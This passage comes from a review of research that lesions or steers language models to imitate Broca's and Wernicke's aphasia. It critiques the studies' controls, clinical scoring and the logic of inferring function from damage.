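To find the experts that mattered, they damaged each of the 1,024 in turn by replacing its weights with random numbers. After each replacement, they gave the model two tests and then restored the expert. One test used 17,824 pairs of sentences and measured how well the model's judgements of similarity in meaning correlated with people's. The other used 26,000 pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and measured how often the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability.

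Damaging a single expert rarely did much harm. The main exception was an expert in the first layer, whose loss lowered the correlation on the meaning test from 0.569 to 0.447 and the accuracy on the grammar test from 75.4% to 71.8%. That expert and three others were among the 15 most important for both tests. The researchers excluded these four from the later damage so they could target meaning and grammar separately.

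Of the 1,024 experts, 551 lowered the meaning score when damaged and 1,020 lowered the grammar score. The second number is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that grammar depends on a smaller set of specialised experts. The type of damage may partly explain it. An expert with random weights still produces output, which interferes with the rest of the model, so replacing almost any expert's weights could do some harm even if that expert had no special role in grammar.

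The researchers then ranked the experts by how much harm each had caused when damaged, and damaged them in groups. Damaging the top 10% of the 551 experts for meaning (about 55) lowered the correlation to 0.107. Damaging the top 10% of the 1,020 experts for grammar (about 102) lowered the accuracy to 57.4%. Guessing would give 50% on the grammar test, so the model lost about 71% of its above-chance performance there, compared with 81% of its correlation on the meaning test. The loss was somewhat larger on the meaning test even though the researchers damaged about half as many experts, which gives some support to their view that the model's handling of meaning is more concentrated.

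The study lacks two comparisons. First, it doesn't test random damage of equal size, and scrambling any 100 of 1,024 experts might badly disrupt a model. Second, it reports how damage to the "meaning" experts affects the meaning test and how damage to the "grammar" experts affects the grammar test, but not how each kind of damage affects the other test. If both kinds of damage hurt both tests equally, the model would have a general impairment rather than two types of aphasia. Neurologists require this second comparison before they assign a function to a brain region.

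### Comparing the damaged models with patients' speech

To compare their models with patients, Wang and colleagues selected 313 samples from people with Broca's aphasia and 63 from people with Wernicke's from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded interviews. They planned to measure similarity of meaning, richness of vocabulary and sentence structure, but they present evidence from only one question, about how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

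A patient with Wernicke's aphasia answered with phrases like "she gets breasted food", and the model with damaged meaning experts produced "understand the process of a process". Both phrases are fluent but make little sense, so the model resembles the patient fairly well, at least in this one example.

The match for Broca's aphasia is weaker. The patient repeated short, relevant phrases about bread, jam and peanut butter, and finished with folding and eating the sandwich. The model with damaged grammar experts wrote about a "classic classic classic classic classic" sandwich. Both answers are repetitive, but language models often get stuck in loops whatever has gone wrong. The model's answer also keeps many of the small grammatical words, such as "of", "a" and "with", that people with Broca's aphasia tend to drop.

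A short text's resemblance to aphasic language is weak evidence, because an undamaged model can produce it too. Cong and colleagues asked an intact model, GPT-4o-mini, to write sentences with the simplified grammar typical of some people with aphasia. About half of their raters couldn't reliably tell these sentences from patients' own. The raters often disagreed with one another and saw only brief excerpts, so this doesn't show that the imitation was good, only that it's hard to infer from a few lines of text how they were produced.

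### Choosing components from patients' transcripts

The January 2026 study added random damage of equal size and a clinical score. It also compared OLMoE with OLMo, a model of similar design without separate experts. In OLMo, the researchers damaged small groups of neurons within a layer instead of experts.

They chose the components in a different way this time. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of each model further on the transcripts of people with Broca's aphasia and another on those of people with Wernicke's aphasia. During this training, they gave every weight a score:

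*importance = sum over all training steps of |gradient × weight|*

The gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would affect the model's error on the transcripts. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 adds 0.01 to the weight's score at that step. The researchers added up the scores within each component, ranked the components, and damaged the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% in the original model. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 experts, far fewer than in the 2025 study.

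To check whether the extra training had worked, the researchers used a separate program that they had trained to distinguish the two types of aphasia in the transcripts of 11 other patients. It assigned the intended type to 85% of the texts from OLMoE's Broca copy and 90% of those from its Wernicke copy. For OLMo, the figures were 80% and 95%. These results show that the two groups' transcripts differ in a way a model can learn. But the texts came from models trained to imitate patients, not from the damaged models. The researchers wanted to find out whether damage produces the same difference, so running the program on the damaged models' texts would have been an obvious next step.

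To test what the chosen components do in the intact models, the researchers also switched them off one at a time and measured the effect on different kinds of grammatical judgement. In both models, the components linked to aphasia mattered most for a few kinds, including argument structure, the rules about which nouns a verb requires. ("She devoured" needs an object, but "she ate" doesn't.) The Broca components mattered more for argument structure than the Wernicke components did, which fits the idea that Broca's aphasia affects how people build sentences. Overall, however, the two sets had very similar profiles in OLMo and differed more clearly only in OLMoE.

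For the clinical measure, the researchers adapted the Western Aphasia Battery, keeping only items that a model can answer in writing. They combined the scores for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into the Aphasia Quotient, which runs from 0 to 100. Clinicians treat a score below 93.8 as aphasia. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, at most about one point above this cutoff, so nearly any damage would put a model below it.

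Random damage lowered the scores, and more of it lowered them further. Damage to the chosen components lowered them considerably more, especially at 2%, where the randomly damaged models still did fairly well. The paper shows the damaged models' scores only in a graph, so the exact size of the gap is hard to state. The Broca and Wernicke versions of OLMo ended up with similar scores, but in OLMoE the Wernicke version declined faster.

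Random damage is a necessary comparison but not a sufficient one, because the importance score favours large weights and components that the model uses often, whatever the text. Damaging such components would do more harm than damaging random ones even if they had nothing to do with aphasia. The 2025 study found four experts in OLMoE that mattered for both meaning and grammar, and excluded them from its targets. The January study describes no such step, so its 20 or so experts may include some of those four. A better comparison would rank the components in the same way while training the model on interviews with people without aphasia. If damaging those components lowered the model's score just as much, the patients' transcripts would have contributed nothing.

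The Aphasia Quotient also measures the severity of an aphasia, not its type. A person with Broca's aphasia and a person with Wernicke's can have the same total, and clinicians tell them apart by the pattern across fluency, comprehension, repetition and naming. A difference in total between the two OLMoE versions therefore shows that one is more impaired than the other, but not whether either has the intended type of aphasia.

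As evidence that the damaged models imitate types of aphasia, the study relies on answers to the question "How are you today?" The OLMoE version with Broca damage replied "Yes", while the randomly damaged version said that it was doing well. The OLMo version with Wernicke damage replied "You are not an AI model." The Broca reply is short, and the Wernicke reply is fluent and beside the point, but one question can't establish a type of aphasia in a person or a model. The researchers already had most of what they needed for a stronger test, since they scored the four parts of the battery separately before adding them up. A model with Broca's aphasia should lose most of its points on spontaneous speech and keep most of its points on comprehension, while one with Wernicke's aphasia should do badly on comprehension and still produce long, fluent answers.

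## Where damaged models fail differently from people

The researchers who imitated Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia chose their damage with those disorders in mind. A group at Stanford University instead applied damage throughout its models, without aiming at any type of aphasia, and recorded the resulting errors. Most of these errors don't look much like those of a patient with aphasia.

### The Text Aphasia Battery

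Clinical tests assume someone who can see, hear and speak. For programs that only read and write, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, adapted a short clinical test called the Quick Aphasia Battery, with help from speech-language pathologists. Their version has four parts with five items each:

| Part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connected text | write three to five sentences | "Tell me about your first job" |
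| Word comprehension | pick one of six words | "Which one is an animal with a mane?" |
| Sentence comprehension | answer yes or no | "Are witnesses questioned by police?" |
| Repetition | copy a word or sentence exactly | "catastrophe" |

Simple rules can score the last three parts. For connected text, a rater decides whether each of 19 features is present, including trouble finding words (anomia), invented words, missing grammatical words, false starts, repetition, and "empty speech", which is fluent but carries little information. The list comes from a clinical scale that rates 27 features of recorded speech on five points each.

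Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash usually rates the texts, using a definition and an example of every feature. To check its ratings, five speech-language pathologists labelled 561 texts, 306 from people with aphasia and 255 from damaged models. More than one pathologist labelled 82 of these texts, which allowed a comparison between experts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Weighted toward common features, it was 0.286 among the experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority view.

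Roll and colleagues call this comparable performance, and it is, but mainly because the experts agreed so little. Transcripts leave out intonation and gesture, which may explain the disagreement. Averages over thousands of texts can still be informative when single labels are this unreliable, provided the errors are random. The errors won't cancel out if Gemini is systematically biased, for instance if it treats machine-like text differently from a person's.

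### Damage to seven kinds of weights

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) applied the battery to five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about one billion weights. Three had also been trained to follow instructions.

Each layer of these models has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part uses four matrices (tables of weights). The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens influence the current one, and the value and output matrices determine what those tokens contribute. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, using three matrices called gate, up and down.

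The researchers damaged one matrix in one layer at a time, setting each of its weights to zero with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% and leaving the rest unchanged. This gave about 2,500 lesions and 112,426 answers to 20 prompts. Gemini labelled all the answers, including the one-word ones, so the results describe symptoms rather than how many questions a model got right.

For comparison, Gemini also labelled 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, the collection of recorded interviews that Wang's group used. A thousand came from people with each of five types of aphasia, and a thousand from people without aphasia.

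### Symptoms in people and in models

Gemini detected anomia in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the damaged models' answers, and unclear meaning in 45.2% of the human texts and 14.4% of the answers. The models repeated themselves much more often, in 43.4% of answers compared with 10.9% of human texts. A sixth of the human texts came from people without aphasia, so the patients' rates are probably higher. For example, if all the texts from people without aphasia were clear, the patients' rate of unclear meaning would be 54%.

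Symptoms also cluster more in people than in damaged models. In the texts the pathologists labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in patients, but only three pairs did in models. A rule for recognising the classical syndromes matched 50 of the 306 patients' texts and none of the 255 from models.

Roll and colleagues think the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain learns and processes language. They conclude that disrupting language in other systems won't necessarily produce the same symptoms. If they are right, this is a problem for the South Carolina method, which treats a model's errors as if a patient had made them.

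However, one of their supplementary tables complicates the comparison. It covers only longer texts, namely patients' stories and the models' connected text, and it includes the models before damage. The figures are the average percentage of texts with each symptom in a category:

| Category | Patients | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
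| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Sound | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases, straying off topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

The damaged models repeated themselves and strayed only slightly more than the intact ones. Both problems probably had more to do with the models always choosing the most probable token, which easily leads small models into loops. Models with instruction training also had 81% fewer symptoms than those without, which suggests that many of the symptoms had little to do with lesions.

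Roll's group acknowledges that the lesions seem to amplify the models' existing tendency to repeat. The table supports the stronger reading that the main comparison is largely between people and small language models, whether or not the models are damaged. The damage didn't produce the patients' symptoms, but on average it had little effect of any kind. Many of the lesions were mild, and averaging them with the severe ones hides any effects of the severe ones.

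Speech also differs from writing because even healthy people restart sentences and go back over words when they tell a story aloud, and transcripts keep these false starts. A fairer test would use only lesions that clearly changed a model's answers. It would also subtract the intact model's symptoms from the damaged model's, and healthy speakers' symptoms from the patients'.

### Attention and feed-forward damage

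Comparing damage to different parts of the model avoids most of these problems because the same models answered the same prompts. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and in 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms also differed. When the 21 symptom rates are treated as coordinates, the average profiles for the two kinds of damage were 3.73 percentage points apart, or 8.05 when the whole matrix was removed.

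The symptoms of attention and feed-forward lesions differ reliably (*p* = 0.0004) but only slightly. A classifier trained to tell from the symptoms of a single lesion which type of weights was damaged was right about 55% of the time on models it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to work out where a model is damaged from the errors it makes.

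It is also unclear which symptoms each kind of damage causes. According to the paper's summary, feed-forward damage makes answers vague, formulaic or off topic, while attention damage mostly affects sound and fluency. After correction for the number of comparisons, only unclear meaning and false starts clearly differed between the two, and both were more common after feed-forward damage. The result for false starts goes against the summary, because they are a fluency symptom.

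On a subset of answers, ratings by a second model, Google's smaller Gemma 4, showed about as large a gap between damage to the key matrix and feed-forward damage as Gemini's did (9.9 and 9.2 points). But the two raters tended to disagree about the direction of the differences, with a similarity of −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two kinds of damage do seem to have different effects, since simple measures such as the share of letters in the text also separate them, but how those effects are described depends on the rater.

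### Early and late layers

Missing word endings, missing grammatical words and very short sentences were most common after damage to the first layers. Unclear meaning, invented words and related-word errors came mostly from damage to the first half of the model. Symptoms of sound and fluency, such as halting text and near-miss words, peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect.

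Roll and colleagues speculate that a model handles meaning and grammar as early as it can, and the details of wording in layers nearer the output. The evidence for the later peak in sound symptoms is thin. The researchers rescaled each symptom to run from its own lowest rate to its highest, so a rare symptom looks as striking as a common one. Sound symptoms appeared in about 0.2% of answers on average, or only about 200 answers per symptom, spread over every layer, matrix and severity.

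In the South Carolina preprint, semantic errors peaked in the middle layers. This conflicts less with the findings of Roll's group than the word "middle" suggests, because layers 8 to 20 of 40 are in the first half of the model, 20% to 50% of the way through. The South Carolina team's later study conflicts more, because it placed semantic errors roughly 43% to 73% of the way through and invented words in the last third, where Roll's group saw almost no effect of damage.

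The kind of damage could explain much of this. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the numbers it received and passes on the sum. When researchers set a matrix to zero, the layer usually adds less, or something less specific, and the contributions of earlier layers still get through. Strong noise makes the layer add wrong numbers instead. If this happens in the last few layers, few or no later layers can compensate, so garbled words are a natural result. The size of the effects fits this account. Zeroing a matrix in one layer of a seven-billion-weight model caused no detectable symptoms, whereas noise in one layer could silence the South Carolina team's model, which is nearly twice as large.

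The two groups may also have given different names to the same failure. After one lesion in its first layer, a Gemma model answered a question by writing "the" repeatedly. That would presumably count as no response on a naming test, and the later South Carolina study found that damage to early layers mostly led to no response. Gemini labelled the Gemma answer short, formulaic and unclear, which adds to the early-layer peaks for grammar and meaning. A semantic error in the naming test must be a specific wrong word, whereas the battery's meaning category also includes vague text and invented words.

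Differences in model size and task could also matter. Researchers could find out fairly easily by applying both noise and zeroing to one model and scoring the same answers under both schemes.

### The argument over types of aphasia

*Emergent modularity in large language models*, a preprint from early 2025, and a January 2026 study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues both reported human-like types of aphasia in damaged models. Roll's group objects that a label like "Broca's" covers patients who differ a good deal, so showing that a model resembles the label is a weak result. They argue that researchers should compare all the symptoms, including those that don't fit.

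Roll and colleagues found some resemblances between damaged models and people with aphasia. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, key-matrix damage scored 0.81 with anomic aphasia, gate damage 0.67 with Broca's and up-matrix damage 0.59 with Wernicke's. Only the first match remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Key-matrix damage also scored 0.70 with people who had no aphasia. Anomic aphasia is usually the mildest type, so its match with key-matrix damage may just mean that the damage was mild.

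The criticised researchers could reasonably reply that nobody expects a stroke in a random place to cause Broca's aphasia, and that an average over 2,500 lesions can't show whether a well-chosen lesion would. Wang's group used patients' transcripts to choose which components to damage and compared the results with random damage. Roll's group damaged one matrix at a time and never searched for a combination. The criticised researchers could also point to the unreliable labels and to how little the lesions changed the models.

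Researchers who damage language models to imitate aphasia have a weaker answer to the criticism that they look only for similarities between models and patients, because a model that imitates Broca's aphasia should also lack the problems that patients with Broca's don't have.

### Searching for a lesion that sounds like a patient

Five months later, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reported the kind of search that Roll's group had left out. The work, separate from the South Carolina project, came from the University of Southern California and other institutions. It covered 11 models, from under one billion to 13 billion weights, and two AphasiaBank tasks: telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

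The team first trained a classifier to sort texts into five classes: healthy speech, anomic or conduction aphasia (which are hard to tell apart in free speech), Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and "model scrambles". The last class contains machine failures such as endless loops, stray brackets and canned apologies. Without this class, the classifier would have to label every broken answer as some kind of human speech.

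The classifier was right 83% of the time on texts with no copy in its training data, but it recognised only 38% of the Wernicke's aphasia transcripts. Most of the people in its test data had another recording in the training data, so it would probably do somewhat worse with new speakers.

The search then damaged attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer. For each model, task and target type, it had three steps:

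1. Switch off each head alone and rank the heads by how likely the classifier thinks it is that the answer shows the target type.
2. Switch off the top-ranked heads together, adding one at a time, until that probability passes 50%.
3. Switch heads back on wherever the probability stays above 50% without them in the lesion.

This worked in 54 of 66 cases, including 15 of 22 for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. In the other 12, the model produced scrambled text. With 101 of its 1,600 attention heads turned off, Llama-2-13B-chat still wrote that it knew the story of Cinderella, but its version was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." Human experts agreed with the classifier on about 90% of the damaged models' answers, so the search wasn't just exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

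The team also retested the older method from *Emergent modularity*, which chooses damage by how closely the wording of a model's answer resembles patients' transcripts. In 36 cases, it produced aphasic speech twice, and neither case was Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. The classifier labeled 35 of 47 answers as scrambled. The older method's own measure classified even an undamaged model's Cinderella story as Broca's aphasia.

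The retest wasn't entirely fair, because it scored the older method with the same classifier that had guided the new one. It also used different models and only text, whereas the original study's models handle both images and text. Still, it seems clear that similar wording is a poor guide to whether a model sounds like a patient.

### A type of aphasia in one answer

The search produced the intended type of aphasia in the answer it was optimising. The researchers then gave the models with Broca and Wernicke lesions the other story task and the battery's connected-text prompts. Of the 184 answers long enough to score, one showed the intended type.

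The study's most important result is that the damaged models didn't keep their aphasia type when the subject changed, whereas a person with Broca's aphasia still has it after switching from Cinderella to sandwiches. The lesions did lasting harm, since the damaged models got a median of 4 of the battery's 15 short-answer items right, against 8.5 for the same models intact. But the harm was general, and the aphasia type came from searching through many combinations of attention heads until one answer happened to look right. Every other search method in the study had much the same problem.

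The paper's claim that the search isolates circuits for distinct language functions is therefore hard to accept. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in the same model shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times as many as expected by chance. Switching off a head that made an answer more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too. The researchers call this entanglement. A simpler description would be that these heads matter for writing a coherent story, and the kind of incoherence the classifier detects depends on exactly which heads are missing.

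The position of the disabled attention heads means little in some cases. In Llama-2-13B-chat, turning off any one of 1,305 of the 1,600 heads did not change a word of the Cinderella story. These heads tied in the ranking, and the search added tied heads in order from the first layer upwards. The location of a large lesion that includes many of them therefore partly reflects this tie-breaking rule.

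### Trying to undo the damage

The researchers also tried to reverse the lesions without switching the heads back on. They had each intact model read the transcripts of patients and of healthy speakers, and recorded its internal numbers at each layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

*aphasia direction = average for patients − average for healthy speakers*

If a lesion pushes the model along this direction, taking the direction out should bring normal speech back. The team tried this in two ways, removing the direction after every layer or pushing the model the opposite way at a single layer. It repeated both with random directions:

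| Attempt | Target type gone | Fluent, healthy-sounding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the lesion's own direction | 53 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| Remove a random direction | 151 of 162 | 34 of 162 |
| Push against the lesion's own direction | 1,643 of 1,728 (95%) | 167 (9.7%) |
| Push along a random direction | 4,720 of 5,184 (91%) | 271 (5.2%) |

Removing the lesion's own direction eliminated the aphasia in 53 answers, but 52 of those were model scrambles and none were normal. Removing a random direction eliminated the aphasia almost as often and sometimes left a normal answer. The pushes are a fairer comparison because they were equal in size, and there the lesion's own direction had a modest advantage.

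None of these attempts brought back the intact model's answer. Switching a single head back on usually didn't help either. For a typical lesion, 83% of the heads were individually essential to the aphasic answer, but restoring one of these heads produced scrambled output 80% of the time and healthy speech only 13% of the time. The patient-like answer seems to be a narrow, unstable case among the many ways the model can fail.

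### Steering an intact model

Adding the direction to an undamaged model worked better. The classifier found Broca's aphasia in all 11 models on both tasks, and Wernicke's in 12 of the 22 combinations of model and task. Two human experts then labelled answers from seven of the models. For each type of aphasia, at least one expert recognised it in 58% of the answers meant to show it.

Unlike the lesions, steering carried over to new prompts. Here are the experts' labels on prompts that had played no part in choosing the settings:

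| Steered towards | Answers | Labelled Broca's | Labelled Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 76 | 44 | 9 |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 77 | 13 | 44 |

An answer counts here if either expert chose the label. This is a generous standard, but the two experts agreed on 80% of all steered answers. Steering towards Broca's aphasia also broke the models quite often, and at least one expert called 37 of those 90 answers scrambles.

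The classifier often missed this. It had helped to choose the steering settings, and on the task used for that choice it labelled all 14 Broca-steered answers as Broca's aphasia, but the experts considered nine of them scrambles. On another task, it misclassified an answer that consisted of the word "Question", 171 line breaks, "yes" and "no". This is a good reason to have people check the results of any search guided by a classifier.

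Successful steering doesn't show that models break down as people do, because the direction comes from patients' own speech. The researchers supplied the pattern that they then found in the answers. An actor with a healthy brain can also imitate Broca's aphasia after listening to enough patients. The experiment does show that a model's internal numbers separate Broca's from Wernicke's aphasia to some extent. The directions for the two types were very similar, at 0.79 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is identical, but the small part specific to Wernicke's was enough to produce answers classified as that type in every model.

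### Undamaged models and aphasic brains

Researchers at the University of Tokyo compared the internal activity of undamaged language models with the brain activity of patients. IRCN's *A similarity between language models and aphasia points to diagnoses for both* describes their 2025 study, which started from the observation that chatbots, like people with Wernicke's aphasia, can be fluent and wrong.

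The researchers used energy landscape analysis, a method from physics that treats the state of a system as a ball on an uneven surface. The ball settles in deep hollows and keeps rolling on shallow ground. They computed these surfaces from the resting brain activity of people with several types of aphasia and from the internal signals of publicly available models. The models' signals moved much like those of patients with certain types of aphasia, including Wernicke's.

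Takamitsu Watanabe, who led the work, suggested that a rigid internal pattern might limit how flexibly chatbots use stored information. He said the team was not claiming that chatbots have brain damage.

This similarity is in how activity changes over time, and it can exist without any similarity in language. A chatbot that invents a fact usually does so in clear, grammatical sentences, while a person with Wernicke's aphasia may know the fact but lack the words for it. The Stanford results also support this distinction, at least for small models. Empty speech, which is typical of Wernicke's aphasia, appeared in 14.1% of the human texts but only 0.2% of the damaged models' answers.

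## What damage shows about the parts of a model

Fridriksson and colleagues want to infer what parts of a transformer do from the errors that damage to those parts causes. They argue that if damage to one part leads to the same errors as damage to a brain region, this is evidence that the two perform related computations. If the errors resemble no human deficit, they would conclude that the part doesn't process language the way brains do. Both inferences are riskier than they look. If noise in a model's twelfth layer makes it call a sheep a "goat", for example, that layer doesn't necessarily handle meaning.

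### Necessity, sufficiency and dissociation

A part is necessary for a task if the task fails without it. A car won't start without a charged battery, so the battery is necessary. A part is sufficient if it can do the task by itself, which the battery can't. Damage experiments test only for necessity. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) cautions that these experiments don't show that the damaged units could do the task alone, or that researchers have found all the units involved.

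Necessity alone says little about function, since a model's first layer is necessary for naming pictures, adding numbers and writing poems alike. Like neurologists, researchers also need to know which abilities survive the damage. Here is an invented example with two tasks:

| | Naming | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 95% | 95% |
| Part A damaged | 40% | 90% |
| Part B damaged | 90% | 40% |

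Damage to part A impairs naming and largely spares arithmetic, which is a single dissociation. Part A may be specialised for naming, but naming may also just be the more fragile task, which damage anywhere would impair first. The result for part B rules out the second explanation, because damage there impairs arithmetic more than naming. Together the two results are a double dissociation, which neurologists have traditionally treated as good evidence that two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain.

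The South Carolina preprint does not make this kind of comparison, because both of its tests measure language. Damage that ruins naming might ruin arithmetic just as thoroughly. The types of naming error vary with the damaged layer, but this does not show whether the layer has any special connection with language.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used an exact simulation of the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

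Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 or so were each necessary for only one or two games. By the usual logic, a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong would be specialized for that game.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if its program relies on an operation that the missing transistor supported. Another game might need the same transistor for a different purpose. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, because a whole game uses too many at once.

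Picture naming has the same problem, because the model has to process the instruction, take information from the picture, choose a word, and stop after writing it. A layer that is necessary for naming could be necessary for any one of these steps.

A transistor is arguably too small a part for a fair comparison. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying the entire graphics chip might reveal a rough division of labour, though they wouldn't call that understanding. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The ones with no picture all have damage to the video card. She is right that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

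That criticism seems a little harsh, since the neuropsychologist at least knows which part to replace. But her method worked because engineers had put most of the display functions on one card. Nobody designed language models that way, so researchers have to find out whether they contain anything comparable.

### When other layers compensate

A language model can often work around damage, unlike the microprocessor, which has few spare parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a Google DeepMind model with seven billion weights. They gave it prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays (baseball), and measured each layer's importance in two ways: how much the layer's own output raised the score of the model's preferred answer, and how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output.

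For most layers and prompts, the second number was smaller than the first, even though disabling a layer also deprives later layers of information they would have used. When the researchers disabled an attention layer, a later one often increased its own contribution. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

Suppose layer 18 adds 3 points to the score for "baseball" and layer 20 adds 1. Without layer 18, layer 20 adds 3 instead, so the total drops only from 4 to 3. Layer 18's contribution in the damage experiment would therefore be measured as 1 point, although it normally adds 3.

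This compensation happens within a single calculation, without any relearning. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found it in several families of models when they disabled single attention heads as the models processed ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied a good deal between prompts, sometimes overshooting. Part of it occurs because a model rescales its internal numbers to a standard overall size before making its prediction, so removing one contribution can make the others larger.

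Information can also be spread so widely that no single unit matters much. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), disabling a unit that distinguishes grammatical words like "the" from words with more content had almost no effect on the model's predictions. The researchers attribute this to many other units carrying the same information. They recommend removing it from all the units at once, because damaging units one by one underestimates the information's importance.

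The South Carolina preprint suggests that layers 1 to 5 withstood damage because they are redundant or because they are less critical. If two layers back each other up, damaging either one does little but damaging both may severely impair the model, whereas the model could do without two unimportant layers. The team damaged only one layer at a time, so it can't tell which explanation is true. Forty layers make 780 pairs, so testing every pair at a few noise levels would take fewer runs than the original 7,200.

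### When damage does too much

Damage can also exaggerate a part's importance. Suppose a number inside the model stays between −2 and 2 for all ordinary text, and noise in the weights pushes it to 9. No such value reached the later layers during training, so their output may be nonsense whatever the damaged part used to do. A drop in performance after such damage therefore doesn't prove that the model relied on that part.

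Many interpretability researchers therefore replace a part's output with one the model might really produce. The part then carries the wrong information, but in a form that later layers can usually handle. McGrath's group took replacement values from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied considerably from one replacement to another, so researchers need to average over quite a few.

The South Carolina team could check its layer results by damaging the same layers in this way. If semantic errors still peaked in the middle layers, the peak would be less likely to be a side effect of the noise. Yang and colleagues chose noise over deletion partly because the resulting errors matched those of patients better, which makes sense when the goal is to imitate patients. But choosing the kind of damage for its patient-like errors makes those errors weaker evidence about how the model is organised.

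The amount of damage matters too, because the choice of units makes less difference as more of them are disabled. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports the effect of disabling units that the researchers had linked to grammar. Disabling 0.5% of the model's units lowered performance on a grammar test by 5.34% when they used these units, and by 0.97% when they chose units at random. At 5% of units, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%. Disabling the selected units therefore did over five times as much harm as disabling random ones in the smaller lesion, but only about 1.2 times as much in the larger one.

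### Double dissociations without modules

Even a double dissociation doesn't guarantee separate parts. Some patients read concrete words like "desk" better than abstract ones like "truth", and others show the reverse, but this doesn't prove that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced both patterns by damaging a small network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings, although the network had no separate components for concrete and abstract words.

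Damage to the connections leading from spelling towards meaning tended to impair mainly the reading of abstract words. Damage to a later step, which refined the network's first rough version of a meaning, tended to impair mainly the reading of concrete words. However, a random lesion in either place could produce either pattern. Two patients with opposite problems might therefore differ only in which connections they happened to lose.

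*Commentary on Thomas* lists other examples, including some patients who struggle with regular past tenses like "walked" and others who struggle with irregular ones like "went". Some researchers took this pattern as evidence that the brain has separate mechanisms for rules and words, but others reproduced it in a single integrated network.

Some modellers reply that a network whose parts all have the same function can't produce a genuine double dissociation. Plaut's network did have pathways with different functions, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a module. But those pathways didn't specialise in concrete or abstract words, just as the transistors didn't specialise in games. The division between pathways therefore needn't match the division between tasks.

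The cognitive scientist Chater accepts that double dissociations can't reveal modules, but still finds patient data useful. If a class of models can't reproduce even a single dissociation, that is a strong argument against those models. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, a pattern that is hard for certain networks to imitate.

By this reasoning, the South Carolina group's most informative result may be that the damaged model makes formal errors less often than patients do. This difference is a good reason to doubt that the model retrieves words as people do, and it doesn't depend on knowing what any layer does.

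### Language-selective units

Interpretability researchers often borrow methods from neuroscience, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes. One is the localizer, in which neuroscientists scan people during two similar tasks, such as reading sentences and reading lists of invented words, and look for brain regions that respond more to one than to the other. Badr AlKhamissi and other researchers at EPFL used the same approach to find language-selective units in language models, and disabling those units impaired the models' language.

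The method has worked less well for other abilities. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied it to 16 models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. To find units for reasoning about other people's minds, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard and easy sums. They then disabled the 1% of units that responded most strongly, the 1% that responded least, or a random 1%.

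Disabling the most responsive units did no more harm than disabling other units. On one mathematics test, disabling the least responsive units did the most harm. Disabling the "mathematics" units also did more harm on the tests of social reasoning than disabling the "social" units did. A unit's strong activity during a task is evidently a poor guide to whether the task depends on that unit.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) had better results in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* when they selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Each task had pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, they estimated how much the model's preference between the two answers would change if the neuron's value were replaced with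 its value from the other prompt.

They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, actually replaced their values, and tested the model on the other 45 tasks:

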